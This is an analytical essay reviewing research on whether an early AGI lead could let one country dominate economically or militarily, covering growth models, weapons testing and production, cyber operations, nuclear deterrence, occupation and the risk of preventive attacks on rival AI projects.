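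The weaknesses could have been far more valuable if kept secret. Britain read Enigma messages for years because Germany never realised the cipher had been broken, and a state that was the only one to find these weaknesses could have tried the same. Switching to better cryptography later would not protect messages that state had already recorded. An AI lead might therefore last longest in intelligence, where the opponent may not know there is anything to counter.

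### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader might not need a weapon at all if its economy became large enough. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have lately grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more output. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy grew. (Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.)

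In Davidson's illustration, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches

*Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after *t* years, where *k* sets the speed. Take a bloc with 60% of world output and a rival with 40%, and choose *k* so that they start by growing 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc has 69% of the total after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period.

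But countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a country with 25% of world output, like the United States, would lose this race to the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. To win, it would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and America and its allies already have more than half. They would also have to replace imports they now depend on, such as the machines that make advanced chips. Davidson thinks a country might accept a temporary fall in output for the sake of lasting dominance.

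Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, and Germany would then have the robots. Hiram Maxim sold his gun to all the great powers for similar commercial reasons. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would make one. The argument also leaves out that other countries might use force before they fell too far behind.

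### When early leads last

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, models when a lead grows or fades. Its leader and follower differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. In the model, better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Let λ₁ be the rate at which a lead in AI quality grows by itself, or fades if the number is negative, and λ₂ the same for a lead in AI use. Let β measure how much wider use improves the AI, and ρ how much better AI widens its use. An early lead disappears if

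λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

If both leads fade at 20% a year, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though each lead would have faded by itself. A lasting advantage therefore does not strictly require AI that improves itself.

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The early lead faded in only about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

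These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁, which ran from −0.30 to 0.50. About five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, therefore started from the assumption that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Of these, 1,942 (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (between 5 and 6%). The simulations show how much the results depend on λ₁, but they are not evidence that a lasting advantage is likely.

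Sytsma got the upper limit of 0.50 partly by guessing that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software research would survive copying and spying. Rendall and colleagues cite other researchers who think espionage could make any lead short-lived, in which case that fraction should be much smaller.

In the model, the follower also has time to react. Even when the lead was self-reinforcing, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. Sytsma tested a follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried to restrict the leader's access to computing hardware and slow its research. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 6% of those with one. Starting earlier worked better, though the follower would then have to act before it knew which kind of lead it was facing.

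## What stands between AI inventions and victory in war

Even if AI invents weapons very quickly, its owner would still have to test and build them, train people to use them and find the enemy. Against a nuclear power, the owner would also have to prevent retaliation.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two conditions were met. First, the jump in military capability would have to be very fast, because otherwise rivals could roughly keep up through their own AI projects, or attack the leader's project before it succeeded. Second, the jump would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

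Some people think past wars are no guide to how AI will affect war. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI that exceeds human ability to bring an "immediate and total disruption" to strategy and war. The political scientist James Fearon answers this kind of argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes that if AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, and racing to build it would make little sense. He finds it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do.

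### Testing

Complicated weapons fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so they need years of testing. The strongest counterargument is that AI could do much of this testing by simulation. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, makes this argument. It cites an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, and it treats weather as representative of the physics behind modern weapons. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have needed 1.5 × log₂(45,000) ≈ 23 years to produce the same speedup.

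AI also makes trial and error cheap. Six experts paid $20,000 a month each cost $1.44 million a year, and together they might produce one promising idea for breaking a cipher. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI can generate and test a thousand such ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so it is worth using even if each idea is very unlikely to work.

How much AI can speed up weapons development depends on how easily its inventions can be tested. A computer can tell whether a cipher has been broken, but only trials at sea can show whether a new sensor finds real submarines. The enemy's response is even harder to simulate. Excalibur shells did well in American tests, then mostly missed under Russian jamming. AI would probably save years of early testing, but much less of the time spent learning in combat.

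### Production

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, they see reason to doubt that AI will soon let one state make weapons fast enough to dominate the rest. Weisiger adds that firepower between peers is now so intense that no system survives long at the front. An army using AGI would need constant replacements and could fight only as fast as its factories supplied them.

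Robots that build more robots could remove this limit. A robot workforce that doubles every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every two months would take only 20 months. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The first few doublings would depend on existing factories, mines and power stations, and a rival could watch new ones being built.

In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) break warfare down into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They examine how AI would change each one and call their assessment preliminary.

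For the first contest they use a model from the First World War called Lanchester's square law, which ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes. Suppose that *A* advanced aircraft fight *B* cheap ones, and that each advanced aircraft destroys enemies *q* times as fast as a cheap one does. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, the advanced side wins when

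*qA*² > *B*².

With *q* = 9 and 300 advanced aircraft, the left side is 810,000. A force of 950 cheap aircraft gives 902,500 and wins with about 300 left. Fighting strength is proportional to quality but to the square of numbers, so a force three times as large cancels a ninefold advantage in quality.

The larger force also costs less if an advanced aircraft costs more than √*q* times as much as a cheap one. The RAND team estimates that a Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, the 950 cheap aircraft cost as much as about 202 advanced ones.

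The result depends heavily on the assumption that every aircraft can fire at once. If they meet in a series of duels, strength is proportional to *qA*, and the 300 advanced aircraft win easily, by 2,700 to 950. The value *q* = 9 is also open to question. It is the RAND team's estimate of the German Me 262 jet's advantage over the American P-51, which they think is probably about the most anyone can achieve against a capable peer. An AI that invents might well exceed it. But under the square law, even aircraft 100 times as good lose to a force more than ten times as large, so a leader in research would still need many factories.

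### Weapons that need no factory

Cyberweapons avoid the production problem. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, accepts that publicly known cyber operations have mostly had disappointing strategic results. He thinks the main reason is a shortage of the experts they require, and that AI will relieve it.

Weisiger agrees that AGI would be most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but notes that even Russia, with every reason to use all its cyber capabilities against Ukraine, has not disabled Ukrainian society. Many critical systems are also air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks. Fearon points out that disabling an enemy's communications would be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow it with physical force or overthrow the government, which would still require weapons and people.

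The RAND team thinks AI could eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers. An attacker now needs to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, but AI could write software with far fewer flaws. However, an attacker who takes over a network's AI security system may gain control of the whole network. Old software also stays in use for years, and attackers could use AI to search it for flaws before anyone replaces it.

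### Training, doctrine and command

A new weapon system requires thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon doubts that AGI could remove this problem, because part of it is getting people to agree. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) likewise attributes the American difficulty in adopting military AI to institutions rather than technology.

Autonomous weapons would, however, remove much of the need for training. A pilot needs hundreds of hours in the air, while a software update can give a whole fleet the same skill overnight. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team says robotic aircraft could be stored for years like missiles, with occasional tests. An air force of these aircraft would not run short of pilots as Germany's did in 1944, but its commanders would still have to learn what the aircraft were good for.

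Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior commanders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it, rather than have one brilliant AI direct every unit from headquarters. Headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not, however clever they are. This gap in knowledge was part of the trouble on Crete in 1941.

### Finding and predicting the enemy

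Intelligence helps less against an opponent who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two roads, and the defender can block only one. A superintelligent defender would guess right half the time, like anyone else. Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would therefore lose fairly often in war. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 was a gamble, and AGI might have identified it as the best one available but could not have made it safe. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots at first, as current AI does, and opponents to look for them and exploit them.

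AI can also help an army hide. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary first published in War on the Rocks, proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that feed misleading data to an enemy's sensors. For instance, an army could add fake flaws to its genuine radio traffic so that software looking for fakes rejects it. The 2026 RAND report develops the idea with swarms of decoys and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage.

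The team argues mathematically that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that always solves such problems quickly, and the work can grow explosively with their size. If each of 60 radar contacts may be real or a decoy, there are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible combinations. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones. Fearon makes a similar argument, but he takes it from Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, so it isn't independent support.

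No computer can analyse information it does not have. The best response is to collect more, with better sensors or by breaking the enemy's codes. Generous and colleagues list both code-breaking and detecting undersea vehicles among the problems that AI could tackle cheaply.

### Nuclear retaliation

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the most harm it could on the population. A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed practically every enemy nuclear weapon. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

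A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.95% against each. Real failures would not be independent, since one software fault could spoil many attacks at once. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate its chances.

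Missile defence has the same testing problem, and the other side can get around the defences in many ways. Its hypersonic missiles can change course at random and fly alongside decoys. It can also avoid missiles altogether. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. A state could also smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance, as drug traffickers smuggle their goods.

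Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could erode deterrence. They imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever is left. They also allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet. They present these as possibilities and do not show how any of them would work. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that a country could respond to a transparent ocean by putting its missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces.

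The most serious objection to Fearon is that countermeasures take time to develop too. The United States formally began building its first *Columbia*-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to Generous and colleagues, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI produces new ways to defeat these systems every year, the country that owns them may never catch up. Generous and colleagues propose keeping many different means of retaliation ready, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery defeats them all. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

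Some of Fearon's measures are much quicker than building a submarine. A state can keep bombers in the air or put out more decoys if it knows about the threat. An attacker would therefore want to keep its discovery secret, but secrecy would make realistic testing even harder. On balance, Fearon seems right that no sensible government would be confident enough in a disarming strike to try one. Weisiger reaches the same conclusion, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage.

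Nuclear weapons protect only what their owner would risk a nuclear war to keep. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AGI could still help a state win a war against a non-nuclear opponent, or seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. Fearon cites Azerbaijan's conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh, where early use of drones helped.

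### What a victory would achieve

Even a complete military victory may not bring the political result the winner wants, as in Iraq and Afghanistan. Weisiger expects AGI to make this problem worse, if anything. People who suspect that every friendly message is AI propaganda may resist an occupier more stubbornly.

On the other hand, AI could make people easier to persuade or control. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AGI could quickly persuade huge majorities of any view, and expects more distrust and division instead. But an occupier may not need to persuade people. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and an occupier that used robots as police would lose few soldiers and might stay much longer. Such control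 is probably the strongest reason to think that occupations after AGI could go differently from those in Iraq and Afghanistan, at least for a winner willing to rule that way.

### How belief in a wonder weapon could cause a war

A government could start a war over AGI even if it is wrong about the technology. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. He is most concerned about preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The attacker might bomb data centres or chip factories, sabotage power supplies, or kill researchers.

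Let *p* be the probability a leader gives to the rival's AI becoming decisive, *L* the loss if it does, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of a wider war. An attack looks worthwhile if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

If *L* is 100, *C* is 20 and *s* is one half, the leader attacks when *p* is above 0.4. The formula does not include the real power of AGI, so a leader who estimates *p* at 0.5 will attack even if the true figure is 0.05.

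Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If superintelligence really would give the winner a decisive advantage, rivals have good reason to attack first, perhaps with a limited strike that they hope will not bring nuclear retaliation. A racing state can avoid this danger only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, if it can hide a huge project, or if its rivals think they can win the race themselves. In that last case, the racing state's victory is far from assured.

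A RAND exercise gives a little evidence that such beliefs affect policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Real leaders might be more careful, as Truman was during the American nuclear monopoly.

Other considerations weigh against an attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to apply them better. An abstract of his earlier work, reposted as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, notes that uncertainty can make leaders fear the worst, but it can also make them unwilling to risk a war over a danger that may be distant or small.

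Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy aims to make an attack less attractive without winning the race or slowing it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple, which lowers *s* for an attacker. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival's lead would look less frightening and *p* would fall for American leaders too. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

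Mueller's chapter acknowledges two weaknesses in relying on protection. Much of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can choose whichever data centre, power line or employee the defender has left exposed. Some attacks, such as hacking, are also so cheap that attackers may try them even when the chance of success is very small.
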